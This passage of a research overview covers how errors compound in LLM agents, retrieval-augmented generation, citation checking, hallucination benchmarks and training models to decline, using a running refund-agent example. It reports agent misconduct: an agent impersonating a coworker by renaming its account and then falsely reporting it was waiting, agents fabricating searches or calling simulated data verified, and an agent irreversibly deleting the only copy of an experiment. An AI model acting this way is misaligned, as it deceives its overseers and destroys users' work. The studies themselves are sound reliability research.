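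Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery figures and the contrast between fields as directional because they rest on smaller samples than their other results. About 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single first mistake, so the recovery rate doesn't apply to them. An agent can also do harm in a run that solves the task. An audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. In one solved run, the agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long experiment.

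### Whether hard tasks explain the pattern

The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, because some tasks are harder than others and an agent will make more mistakes throughout a hard one. Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy, with a 1% error rate at every step, and 10% are hard, with a 50% error rate, and that no error ever affects a later step. Over all tasks together, these invented rates would make a step wrong 3.6% of the time after a right step and 43% of the time after a wrong one, which is close to the software result.

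Wang and colleagues raise this objection about most of the observational evidence. For instance, they cite an early coding agent running on GPT-4 whose attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The files where the first edit failed may have been harder to edit. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) finds the same problem in software that predicts, during a run, whether the run will fail. Researchers have tested several of these predictors only on runs of many different tasks mixed together, so the predictors may score well by recognising hard tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, predictions made early in a run do little better than chance when the runs being compared are of the same task.

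The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If hard cases cause the errors, the shop should identify those cases at the start and send them to a person. If one error leads to others, the shop should watch for the first error.

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) controls for much of the effect of task difficulty by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. Lee identified the path of tool calls that successful runs had in common and measured how far other runs departed from it. After a call off this path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too, which more than doubled the usual rate. Successful and failed runs were similar through the first half and then diverged, which is hard to explain by task difficulty alone. Restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the path by the midpoint raised their success rate by 8.8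 percentage points.

This makes it likely that errors do spread, although an unusual tool call isn't always a mistake, and tools can return different results in two runs of the same task. How much of TRAVERSE's jump comes from difficulty is still unknown.

### Inheriting an error and making new ones

An early error can cause later ones in two ways. Later steps can inherit the error even when the agent reasons as well as usual, as when the refund agent picks the wrong order at step two and then applies the policy perfectly to that order. A mistake in its history might also make the model more likely to make a different one. Researchers can separate these effects in experiments because they control what the history contains.

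*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on chains of up to eight tool calls. Each tool returned a number, and whether it was odd or even determined which tool the model should call next. The models were tested both with a correct history of earlier calls and with their own history, including any mistakes. On chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, made 57% of its calls correctly with a correct history and 18% with its own. Accuracy with a correct history fell only slightly as chains got longer, so prompt length can't account for most of the gap.

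Noorain and colleagues point out that much of that gap comes from the scoring. Once a model had a wrong number, it had no way to work out the right one, so every later call counted as wrong. They rescored the same answers, giving credit when a model continued correctly from the number it had. On this measure, earlier errors lowered accuracy by 15% for Llama and 32% for another small model, ALLaM 7B. Most of the damage therefore came from carrying a wrong number forward, but some came from new errors. The estimates are rough, and the task was too easy to reveal much about stronger models. Qwen3.6 27B, for example, made no errors in 298 steps.

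Sinha and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment to isolate the second effect. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without written reasoning.

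Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, and another mistake fits a history full of mistakes. Very large models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but they still did worse after seeing errors. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

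By contrast, the Qwen3 thinking models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, stayed just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Most leading models now reason this way, so the 2025 result shouldn't be generalized to all current agents.

Later work suggests the problem persists. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 10–42% after a model saw one earlier mistake and by 24–62% after five. The planted mistakes were random multiple-choice options, so the models were not just repeating errors they would have made anyway. The models also became more confident after seeing an earlier answer, even a wrong one. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from detected failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary models on some kinds of problem, but did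 worse on a test of logical reading. These results don't show how strongly earlier mistakes affect the newest models during long tool-using runs.

Removing earlier turns from the history reduced self-conditioning in the running-total task, where errors left traces only in the text. An agent's errors also affect the world outside the text, so deleting them from the history can do harm. If the harness deletes the record of a wrong refund, the money is still gone, and the agent can no longer know that it needs to be recovered. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes this point in its title, and notes that earlier demonstrations of self-conditioning used planted histories with no environment.

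Retrying has a related weakness. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent that makes more errors per step on a second attempt because the failed first attempt is still in its prompt. Suppose the refund agent's error rate rises from 2% to 5% per step on the retry, every failure is detected, and nothing irreversible has happened yet. One retry would then reduce the 114 failures to about 30, compared with 13 if the second attempt were as reliable as the first. Retrying is still well worth doing under those assumptions.

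### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, although two of its observations had shown what was wrong.

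To find out how common this is, they examined 95 failed runs from two public collections. The runs came from six multi-agent systems working mostly on research questions. For each run, they recorded where the earliest error that led to the failure entered, whether anything in the run contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. Of the errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a search that no agent had performed. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 41 of those 68, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on as before. For example, one agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

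The language model Claude did all the annotating, reading each run in full and filling in a form with 38 fields. Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well it agrees with human annotators across the form, but they could compare 88 of its answers with human labels for the step that decided the failure. Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of runs. It was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some of that lean toward earlier steps is to be expected, because Claude was looking for the origin of the error. The comparison supports the finding that errors enter early, but it doesn't test whether Claude's labels for contrary evidence are accurate.

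The sample also excludes, by design, runs in which an agent noticed the contrary evidence and saved the task, so the study can't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general. But if the labels are roughly right, many of the failures were avoidable with information the system already had.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents tried a new plan, a retry or some other response in 34, but none of these responses fully removed the original error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and later got stuck again in a slightly different way.

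Restarting from an earlier point would often have led to the same error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and the agent would probably have repeated it. For example, a refund agent that guesses the return limit after an empty policy search is likely to guess the same way on a second attempt.

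## Grounding the agent's statements in retrieved documents

To avoid guessing the return limit, the refund agent needs the shop's policy in its prompt. The standard way to put it there is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages that best match a question. (The same method can fetch instructions for the agent's tools.)

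Suppose a customer writes, "My headphones came two weeks ago and I've used them every day, but the bass is too weak for my taste. Can I have my money back?" Clause 4.1 of the shop's policy allows a full refund on any item returned within 30 days of delivery. Clause 4.2 excludes opened headphones unless they are faulty. Her headphones work as designed, so she isn't entitled to a refund, but an agent given only clause 4.1 will issue one.

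### Finding the right clause

*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, Shravya and colleagues, 2026) divides RAG into two phases. First, software indexes the documents before any customer writes. Then, when a question arrives, it searches the index and passes the results to the model.

Building the index starts with splitting the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words. Long passages bring a lot of irrelevant text into the prompt, while short ones can separate a rule from its exception. If the split falls between clauses 4.1 and 4.2, a search for the refund period may return only 4.1. The resulting mistake is hard to spot because the agent quotes the policy accurately but still decides wrongly. Splitting at section headings helps, as does fetching the passages before and after each one found. A policy of two or three pages doesn't need splitting, since the harness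 can put the whole text in the prompt.

The software then indexes the passages by keyword, by meaning or both. A common formula for keyword search is BM25, which search engines adopted widely in the 1990s and 2000s. For a query *x* and a passage *d* it computes

score(x, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d)(k + 1) / [f(t, d) + k(1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl)]

where the sum runs over the words *t* that the query and the passage share. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, so "headphones" counts for more than "customer". The number of times the word occurs in the passage is f(t, d), while |d| is the passage's length and avgdl the average length. The constants *k* and *b* control how much repetition and length matter. With the common settings k = 1.2 and b = 0.75, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length contributes 1.0 times its IDF. Ten occurrences contribute only 1.96 times, and in a passage twice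 as long, a single occurrence contributes 0.71 times.

BM25 is good at finding product codes and clause numbers. It does badly when the customer and the policy use different words, such as "money back" and "refund". The shop will notice that searches return nothing, or mostly irrelevant passages, for questions its staff could answer at once.

Searching by meaning uses embeddings. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the query in the same way, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A high total means a close match, even if the texts have no words in common. But a clause that permits refunds on opened headphones and one that forbids them may have very similar embeddings, because they are about the same thing. When this kind of search goes wrong, it tends to return passages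 on the right topic but for the wrong product or country. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the results.

Neither score reflects whether a document is still in force, so an old policy left in the index will match a question about the return period just as well as the current one. A cluster of wrong refunds just after a policy change is a typical sign of this problem. The shop can delete old versions, or store the dates when each one applied and filter by them. Filtering is safer if some orders keep the terms that applied at purchase, but the software must then filter by the order date rather than today's date.

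The first search is fast but crude because it compares lists of numbers or counts words. A reranker is a slower model that reads the query together with each candidate passage and sorts the candidates again. The shop might fetch 50 passages, rerank them and keep five. If it fetches too few, clause 4.2 never reaches the reranker. If it keeps too many, the clause ends up in the prompt among dozens of others, and the model may overlook it. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that control their own retrieval, cites evidence from 2023 that models often ignore relevant text in the middle of a long input. Newer models are probably better at this, but a short list also costs less to process.

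How the model receives the passages matters too. Sunil and colleagues give a formula in which the model answers from each passage separately, and the software weights the answers by how well the passages matched:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, d) × P(d | x)

This formula handles exceptions badly. Suppose clause 4.1 gets a weight of 70% and clause 4.2 a weight of 30%. The model would approve the refund with 95% probability after reading only clause 4.1, and with 5% after reading only clause 4.2. The combined probability of approval is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%, although anyone who read both clauses would refuse. Sunil and colleagues also give a step-by-step procedure in which the software, like an agent's harness, joins the passages into one prompt, so the model can apply the exception to the rule.

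To find out which of these steps failed, the shop needs a log of each query, the passages it returned and the final prompt. If clause 4.2 wasn't in the index, the preparation failed. If it was in the index but not in the results, the search or the reranker missed it. If it was in the prompt and the agent paid anyway, changing the search won't help.

### Citing a passage and checking it

The harness can instruct the model to name the clause behind every claim. A citation lets a reviewer check a claim quickly, but it doesn't make the claim true. The benchmark *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes two ways a cited claim can fail. In a reference failure, the source doesn't exist or the model has its details wrong. In a content failure, the source exists but doesn't support the claim.

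In one example of a content failure, a model claimed that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. It cited the correct paper, but the test's designers wanted answers that would not change over time. A reader who only looked up the paper's title would have found nothing wrong.

The refund agent commits a reference failure if it cites a clause 7.3 that the policy doesn't have, and a content failure if it cites clause 4.1 for free return shipping, which that clause doesn't mention. Ordinary software can catch a reference failure by looking up the clause number. If the model must also quote the words it relies on, the software can check that the quotation matches the policy word for word. Catching a content failure takes judgement, so a person or another language model has to compare the claim with the passage.

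Fan and colleagues automated both checks for the open web. A language model first extracts claims and their citations from an answer. The software then searches for evidence in up to five rounds, with five candidate sources in each, and opens a few of them in full, including PDFs. It keeps the most relevant text, up to about 1,500 words, and a model checks whether the reference is right and whether the content supports the claim. If the result is inconclusive, the claim goes to a model that does its own searching.

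To test this judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions. SAFE, an earlier method that reads only the snippets a search engine displays, matched 81.8% of the agreed content labels. Opening the full source seems to help, but the gap is only about seven claims in this sample.

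The shop's checker has an easier task because its source documents are already specified, but it can still approve a wrong refund. Suppose the agent writes that goods returned within 30 days earn a full refund and cites clause 4.1. The citation passes both checks, even though the agent has left out other terms that affect this refund. To catch the omission, the checker has to read the whole section on returns and assess whether the policy supports this refund for this product.

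### How much search reduces errors

Web search removes most errors on short factual questions. The reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 55% of SimpleQA's questions correctly without web access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for the same model with web search. About 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

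OpenAI also tested longer answers with and without browsing, using prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or about specific objects such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's older o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer and used a browser to check them. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the reasoning version of GPT-5 got 1.1% of claims wrong on concepts, 1.4% on objects and 3.7% in biographies. With browsing, the rates were 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

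Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed nearly three quarters of the errors, presumably because the model alone is less accurate about individual lives than about general concepts. A small shop's refund policy is a more extreme case, since it may not be in the model's training data at all.

These prompts were also fairly easy. On prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, the same model got 4.5% of its claims wrong even with browsing on, compared with 12.7% for o3, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. Those rates are approximate because human checkers agreed with the automatic grader on only 75% of claims, though OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

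HalluHard is much harder by design. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another model writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. In the first three fields the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and the judge checks up to five claims per answer. To save money, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of those fields and all 200 in programming, so the published rates rest on 500 conversations. They tested web search with two of the strongest models of the time and found these hallucination rates:

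| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning), no search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning), search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

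In programming, the rate is the share of answers with at least one invented package, function or argument. In the other fields, it is the share of claims that failed.

Search cut the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 60% to 30%. Nearly all of that improvement came from research and medicine. The rate was slightly higher with search for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on programming, though differences that small could be chance.

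With search, the models were also much better at citing real sources than at making claims those sources supported. On research questions, search cut reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2, so about half of the claims GPT-5.2 made with search weren't supported by the source it cited. Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. The refund agent shouldn't have this problem, as long as the harness gives it the full clause and not just a title and a snippet.

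HalluHard's hallucination rates of 30% and 60% include true claims that the cited source doesn't support, so they don't measure how often the models make false statements. Without search, the models also had to cite sources from memory, which they do badly. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* reports that GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong in a literature-review test when it had no internet access. OpenAI's tests counted only whether a claim was true, which partly explains their much lower rates.

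The rates are also dated, since newer models have replaced all of those tested. Newer models did better within the benchmark. Without search or extended reasoning, the average rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Today's models probably score below 30%. The gap between finding a source and representing it correctly may last longer, because content failures were far more common than reference failures for every model Fan and colleagues tested.

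More reasoning is an unreliable substitute for better sources. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2 went from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

Law has a longer record of such tests. Magesh, Surani and colleagues found in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that commercial legal research tools hallucinated at rates of up to 33%, even though they retrieved real legal documents. HalluHard takes most of its legal questions from that study, and the two strong models with web search still failed on 33.0% and 35.6% of claims. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the earlier study rated whole answers from specialised products, while Fan and colleagues rated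 single claims from general models. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the legal products have improved.

Even a model that has the right document can misuse it. One part of Google's FACTS benchmark requires models to answer from a document they are given. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 69.6% on this part, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. Claude scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, but the two tests used different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of search alone.

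Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguish hallucinations caused by missing or unused knowledge from those caused by bad reasoning. Retrieval mainly addresses the first kind, because an agent can retrieve the correct 30-day limit and still miscount the days since delivery. Li, Fu and colleagues consider the realistic goal to be reducing hallucination rather than eliminating it.

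If retrieval were perfect and step three never failed, the shop's other five steps, each succeeding 98% of the time, would still leave about 96 cases a day with an error, down from 114. Avoiding 18 wrong refunds at $80 each would save up to $1,440 a day, which easily justifies the work on the index.

### When the agent chooses its own searches

In a fixed pipeline, the software searches once, usually with the customer's own words, and the model must answer from whatever comes back. If the headphone message matches a product guide about bass settings, the model gets that guide. An agent can write its own query, such as "refund opened headphones", read the result and search again. If it reads in clause 4.1 that exceptions follow, it can look for them. It can also answer questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as which warranty applies to a product the customer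 hasn't named.

With that freedom, the agent can make mistakes that a pipeline can't. It may stop too early, repeat a failed search, or decide not to search at all. A separate experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that skipping the search is most dangerous when the model has learned only a little about the subject. They wrote 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and others about works they had invented. Models tended to decline the questions about invented works but guess at the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains faint traces of the obscure works, enough to prompt a model to answer.

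A shop's refund policy is obscure in a similar way, because the model has seen thousands of others like it. The harness should always fetch the returns section first, as a pipeline would, rather than leave that search to the agent's judgement. The agent can then run further searches. This doesn't settle what the agent should do if none of the searches finds anything useful.

Repeated searching also gives an early mistake a way to spread. Mishra and colleagues describe an agent's memory at step *t* as a set, M_t. When the agent retrieves a passage o_t, the passage joins the memory:

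M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {o_t}

When it reasons its way to a conclusion c_t, the conclusion joins the same memory:

M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {c_t}

The agent then uses everything in memory to choose its next action, including the wording of its next query. This scheme does not separate what the agent found from what it inferred.

In the headphone case, the agent might read "the bass is too weak for my taste" and wrongly record in its memory that the customer has reported a defect. It then searches for "refund for defective headphones", and the search correctly returns clause 4.2, which allows a refund for opened headphones if they are faulty. The agent concludes that the shop owes the customer a refund, cites the clause and pays. The clause is real and current, but the refund is a mistake because the agent based its query on the false record of a defect.

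Further searches are unlikely to expose the mistake as long as the agent's queries assume the item is defective. The agent may find the procedure for returning faulty goods and the address to send them to, both of which fit its false belief. By the time it pays, its history contains several genuine passages that seem to confirm a fault nobody reported.

HalluHard offers some indirect evidence that errors persist in this way. In the fields where models had to cite sources, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models conditioning on their own earlier mistakes, the effect that Sinha and colleagues measured with running totals. In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn, apparently because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow fixes. Question difficulty clearly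 matters too, so repeated errors may not explain all of the rise in the other fields. The evidence also concerns answers in a conversation, not an agent's search queries. Mishra and colleagues list compounding hallucination among the risks of agents that control their own retrieval, but it remains unclear how often a false premise steers a real agent's search.

The shop can still guard against it with little extra work. The agent should have to cite evidence for facts about the case as well as for the policy, so "the headphones are defective" would need a line from the customer's message or the order record. A checker comparing that claim with "too weak for my taste" has a good chance of noticing the mismatch. The harness should run this check before the next search, because afterwards the checker will also see a clause about faulty headphones and may be misled by it in the same way. It also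 helps to run one search based only on the customer's original words, which here should bring up the rule for headphones that the customer doesn't like.

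## Making the agent decline when the evidence is missing or misleading

If the refund agent's searches turn up no rule for a customer's case, it should decline to decide. It should pay nothing, promise nothing and pass the case to a person. This is different from denying the refund, which would also be a guess when the agent has found no policy.

### Enough to answer, or correct

In the headphone case, the agent's search may find clauses 4.1 and 4.2, which together settle the matter. It may find only clause 4.1, which covers part of it, or a product guide that doesn't mention returns. Or it may find last year's clause 4.2, which let customers send back opened headphones for any reason.

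If the agent has both current clauses, it can decide. If it has only part of the policy or none of it, it should search again, and decline if that fails. The outdated clause is harder to deal with because it is clear, on topic and wrong, and nothing in it gives the agent a reason to stop.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be right, because a deployed system has no correct answer to check against. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of the time, applied the test correctly to 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples. Last year's policy clause would pass the test. Contradictory text fails, so the test can detect a conflict between the old and new versions of the policy if the search returns both, but it can't detect that the old version is outdated if the search returns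 only that one.

Models in 2024 had difficulty even judging whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer a question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Much of that drop was intended, since the documents often contained the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models often answered incorrectly instead of declining.

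A strict rule of declining whenever the text is insufficient would also have lost the models some correct answers, because they still got 35–62% of such questions right, often from memory and sometimes by luck. The refund agent would lose less under a strict rule, because it has probably never seen this shop's policy in training.

### What small models did with falsified evidence

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tests the same questions with good, diluted, missing and falsified evidence. Its benchmark, GRAB-RAG, has 500 mostly simple factual questions from Natural Questions and 500 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts. Each question comes with five passages. In the diluted condition, two are irrelevant but the answer is still there, so the model should give it. In the missing condition, all five are on related topics but none contains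 the answer.

Setiawan falsified the evidence by replacing the answer in a genuine passage with a plausible wrong one, then mixed the passage with four others that contained no answer. For example, a singer's biography kept her birth year and home town but gave her name as Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. Setiawan could make a clean swap for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

The three models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. When Setiawan told them to decline if the passages lacked enough information, they answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence but 41.6% of those with falsified evidence. When they answered with falsified evidence, they repeated the planted name 63% of the time and gave the right one only 3% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step about whether the text was sufficient lowered the 41.6% only to 37.8%, as one would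 expect, since the falsified text did contain enough information to answer.

The average combines very different results for the two sets of questions. The models answered about 63% of the falsified Natural Questions but only about 20% of the falsified HotpotQA questions. Setiawan suspects that a swapped name often breaks the connection between two facts in HotpotQA, which lets the model detect the inconsistency.

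The test is a little unfair to the models, because they were instructed to answer only from the passages and no passage contradicted the false one. A careful person in the same position would probably have answered too. But the shop still loses its $80, and better wording in the prompt is unlikely to help when the prompt contains no sign of the error.

Setiawan also tried checking answers against the model's own memory. The software asks the question again without any passages, and if the model gives a different answer with at least 50% confidence, the system declines. This cut the answer rate on falsified evidence to 13.3%. However, it also discarded 49.8% of the answers that the models had got right with good evidence, and the share of well-supported questions they answered fell from 79.3% to 33.4%. In a milder version, a separate small model checked whether any passage contradicted the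 answer from memory. This version had an answer rate of 14.0% on falsified evidence and 54.7% on good evidence. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend deploying them.

For the refund agent, such a check could do harm. If the shop has cut its return period from 30 days to 14, a model answering from memory will probably still guess 30. The check would then approve the outdated policy and reject the current one.

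Setiawan didn't test larger models or passages that contradict each other. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) provides some evidence on both. Claude Sonnet 4 detected the inconsistency in every task with contradictory evidence and declined to answer, while many other models relied on a single source. Stronger models have appeared since, so the refund agent may well detect two conflicting return periods in its prompt. But if the search returns only the old period, the prompt will contain no conflict to detect.

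The agent's own earlier messages can also make it less likely to decline. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered the rate of declining by 31.9 percentage points for the model Gemma when the evidence was neutral, and by 6.7 points for gpt-oss. The refund agent therefore shouldn't tell a customer "you should be eligible" before it has read the policy.

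### Questions the documents could not answer

A developer can measure how often a product answers without evidence by asking it questions that its documents don't cover. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, gave three commercial RAG systems the same 1,000 documents and asked each of them 1,000 short factual questions, three times over. The documents turned out to lack the answers to 18 of the questions. The Gemini system answered these anyway in 98.1% of trials, OpenAI's in 22.2% and CustomGPT.ai's in 16.7%. (The paper gives the range as 0–98% at one point, but none of the three products scored zero.)

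All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product had the lowest rate. They disclosed this, kept the graders from knowing which product had written each answer, and published their logs. OpenAI's product, rather than theirs, won on the paper's main score, which subtracts four points for each wrong answer.

The study has other weaknesses. Its 18 questions came from gaps found by accident while the documents were being checked, and 18 is a small sample. CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI differed by a single question, which is too little to rank them. Only the OpenAI and Gemini systems were instructed to decline when the documents lacked an answer, which should have put CustomGPT.ai at a disadvantage. The Gemini system ran a cheaper Flash model with minimal reasoning, so its result may not hold for Google's best models. Still, the gap between it and the other two systems is too wide to be chance.

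The gap comes mainly from how each product handles weak search results, according to do Rosario and colleagues. In 89% of the cases where CustomGPT.ai declined one of the other 982 questions, its search had returned no citations. Gemini's search attached some text to almost every request, and Gemini answered from whatever text it had.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this. All three systems were right 97–98% of the time when they answered. Of the 53 answers that the Gemini system gave without support, 33 were still factually correct, presumably from memory. A system would have no such memory of a private refund policy. In their paper, Do Rosario and colleagues expect the same behaviour to produce confident but invented answers in that case. This seems likely, but they didn't test it.

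### Training a model to decline

In the training experiments described earlier, models stopped declining when only correct answers earned a reward, and often declined everything when declining earned a fixed reward. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both outcomes by making the reward depend on whether the evidence was present. The researchers took questions with known supporting passages, kept those passages in the prompt for half of the examples, and replaced them with related but useless text for the rest. The model could either quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence was insufficient.

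The model earns a reward of 0.5 for following the required format and another 1 for choosing correctly between answering and declining. If answering was the correct choice, it earns more for how closely its quotation and answer match the reference. A guess without evidence or an unnecessary refusal therefore earns only 0.5, while a justified refusal earns 1.5.

After training, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, correctly declined 74.9% of the unanswerable questions in QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, up from 42.2%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. Both figures improved slightly on HotpotQA. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, correct answers on HotpotQA rose from 27% to 89%, but correct refusals fell from 89% to 45%. A rival training method made Qwen3-4B decline too often. It declined 96.6% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions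 but got only 11.5% of the answerable ones right. Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources for repeated runs or larger models, so small differences are weak evidence.

GRACE trains a model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Its training examples deliberately remove evidence but never falsify it, so there is no reason to expect it to help much with last year's clause. It also lets the model add a best guess from memory after stating that the evidence is insufficient. A payment tool can't treat that guess with caution as a reader can, so if the shop used a model like this, its harness would have to stop the agent whenever the disclaimer appeared.

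### Making a failed search visible

Most shops can't retrain the model, but they can change the search. A simple approach is to decline whenever even the best passage has a low similarity score. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested this with small models on a Raspberry Pi. A randomly chosen answerable question scored higher than an unanswerable one 97% of the time when the unanswerable question was on a subject outside the documents, but only 68% of the time when the documents covered the subject without giving the answer. Chance would be 50%. The refund agent will mostly face the second situation, for example when the policy covers opened headphones but not opened hearing aids. The score threshold also reduced correct answers by 2 to 8 percentage points.

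Search by explicit logical conditions gives a clearer signal when evidence is missing. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), Zeng, Deng and colleagues let the agent write queries such as "hearing aid" AND (refund OR return). The software retrieves only passages that meet the conditions, then ranks them with BM25. They compared this with a hybrid search that merges keywords and embeddings. They made 400 questions from each of three datasets unanswerable by removing the supporting passages.

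Averaged over the three datasets, the hallucination rate was 0.128 with hybrid search and 0.083 with logical search, or about 154 and 99 wrong answers in 1,200. The share of questions the agent declined rose from 0.767 to 0.828. Zeng and colleagues think this is because an exact search that keeps failing suggests the evidence is missing, whereas a similarity search always returns the closest matches. The explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it separately.

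When the answer was available, the two methods were about equally accurate on a Wikipedia-sized collection (0.717 and 0.716). Logical search did slightly worse on smaller collections and with a weaker model, which presumably wrote poorer queries. As with any keyword search, an empty result may mean only that the agent used the wrong word, so the agent should try a few synonyms before declining.

### How noisy passages distort stated confidence

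An agent doesn't always report low confidence when its evidence is bad. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to state their confidence in each answer. With ordinary search results, stated confidence and accuracy differed by more than 40 percentage points on average.

To find the cause, researchers gave models the correct passage alone and then added two unhelpful ones. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, calibration got much worse, but the models' stated confidence hardly changed. Irrelevant passages raised confidence, apparently because the models treated more text as more evidence.

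Suppose, using invented figures, that the refund agent reports 90% confidence when it has the current clause and is right 90% of the time. With the old clause added, it might still report 90% confidence but be right only 60% of the time. An 80% confidence threshold would let both groups of refunds through.

Liu and colleagues then used about 2,000 examples to train the models to ignore irrelevant passages and to answer from memory when no passage helps or when passages conflict. In tests with noisy passages, this reduced the average gap from about 41 points to 30, still above the 25 that they cite as unsatisfactory. They didn't test larger models. The rule for conflicts makes sense for general knowledge, but it is wrong for the refund agent, whose memory holds other shops' return periods. When two clauses conflict, the agent needs to find out which one applies.

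### When two versions of the policy conflict

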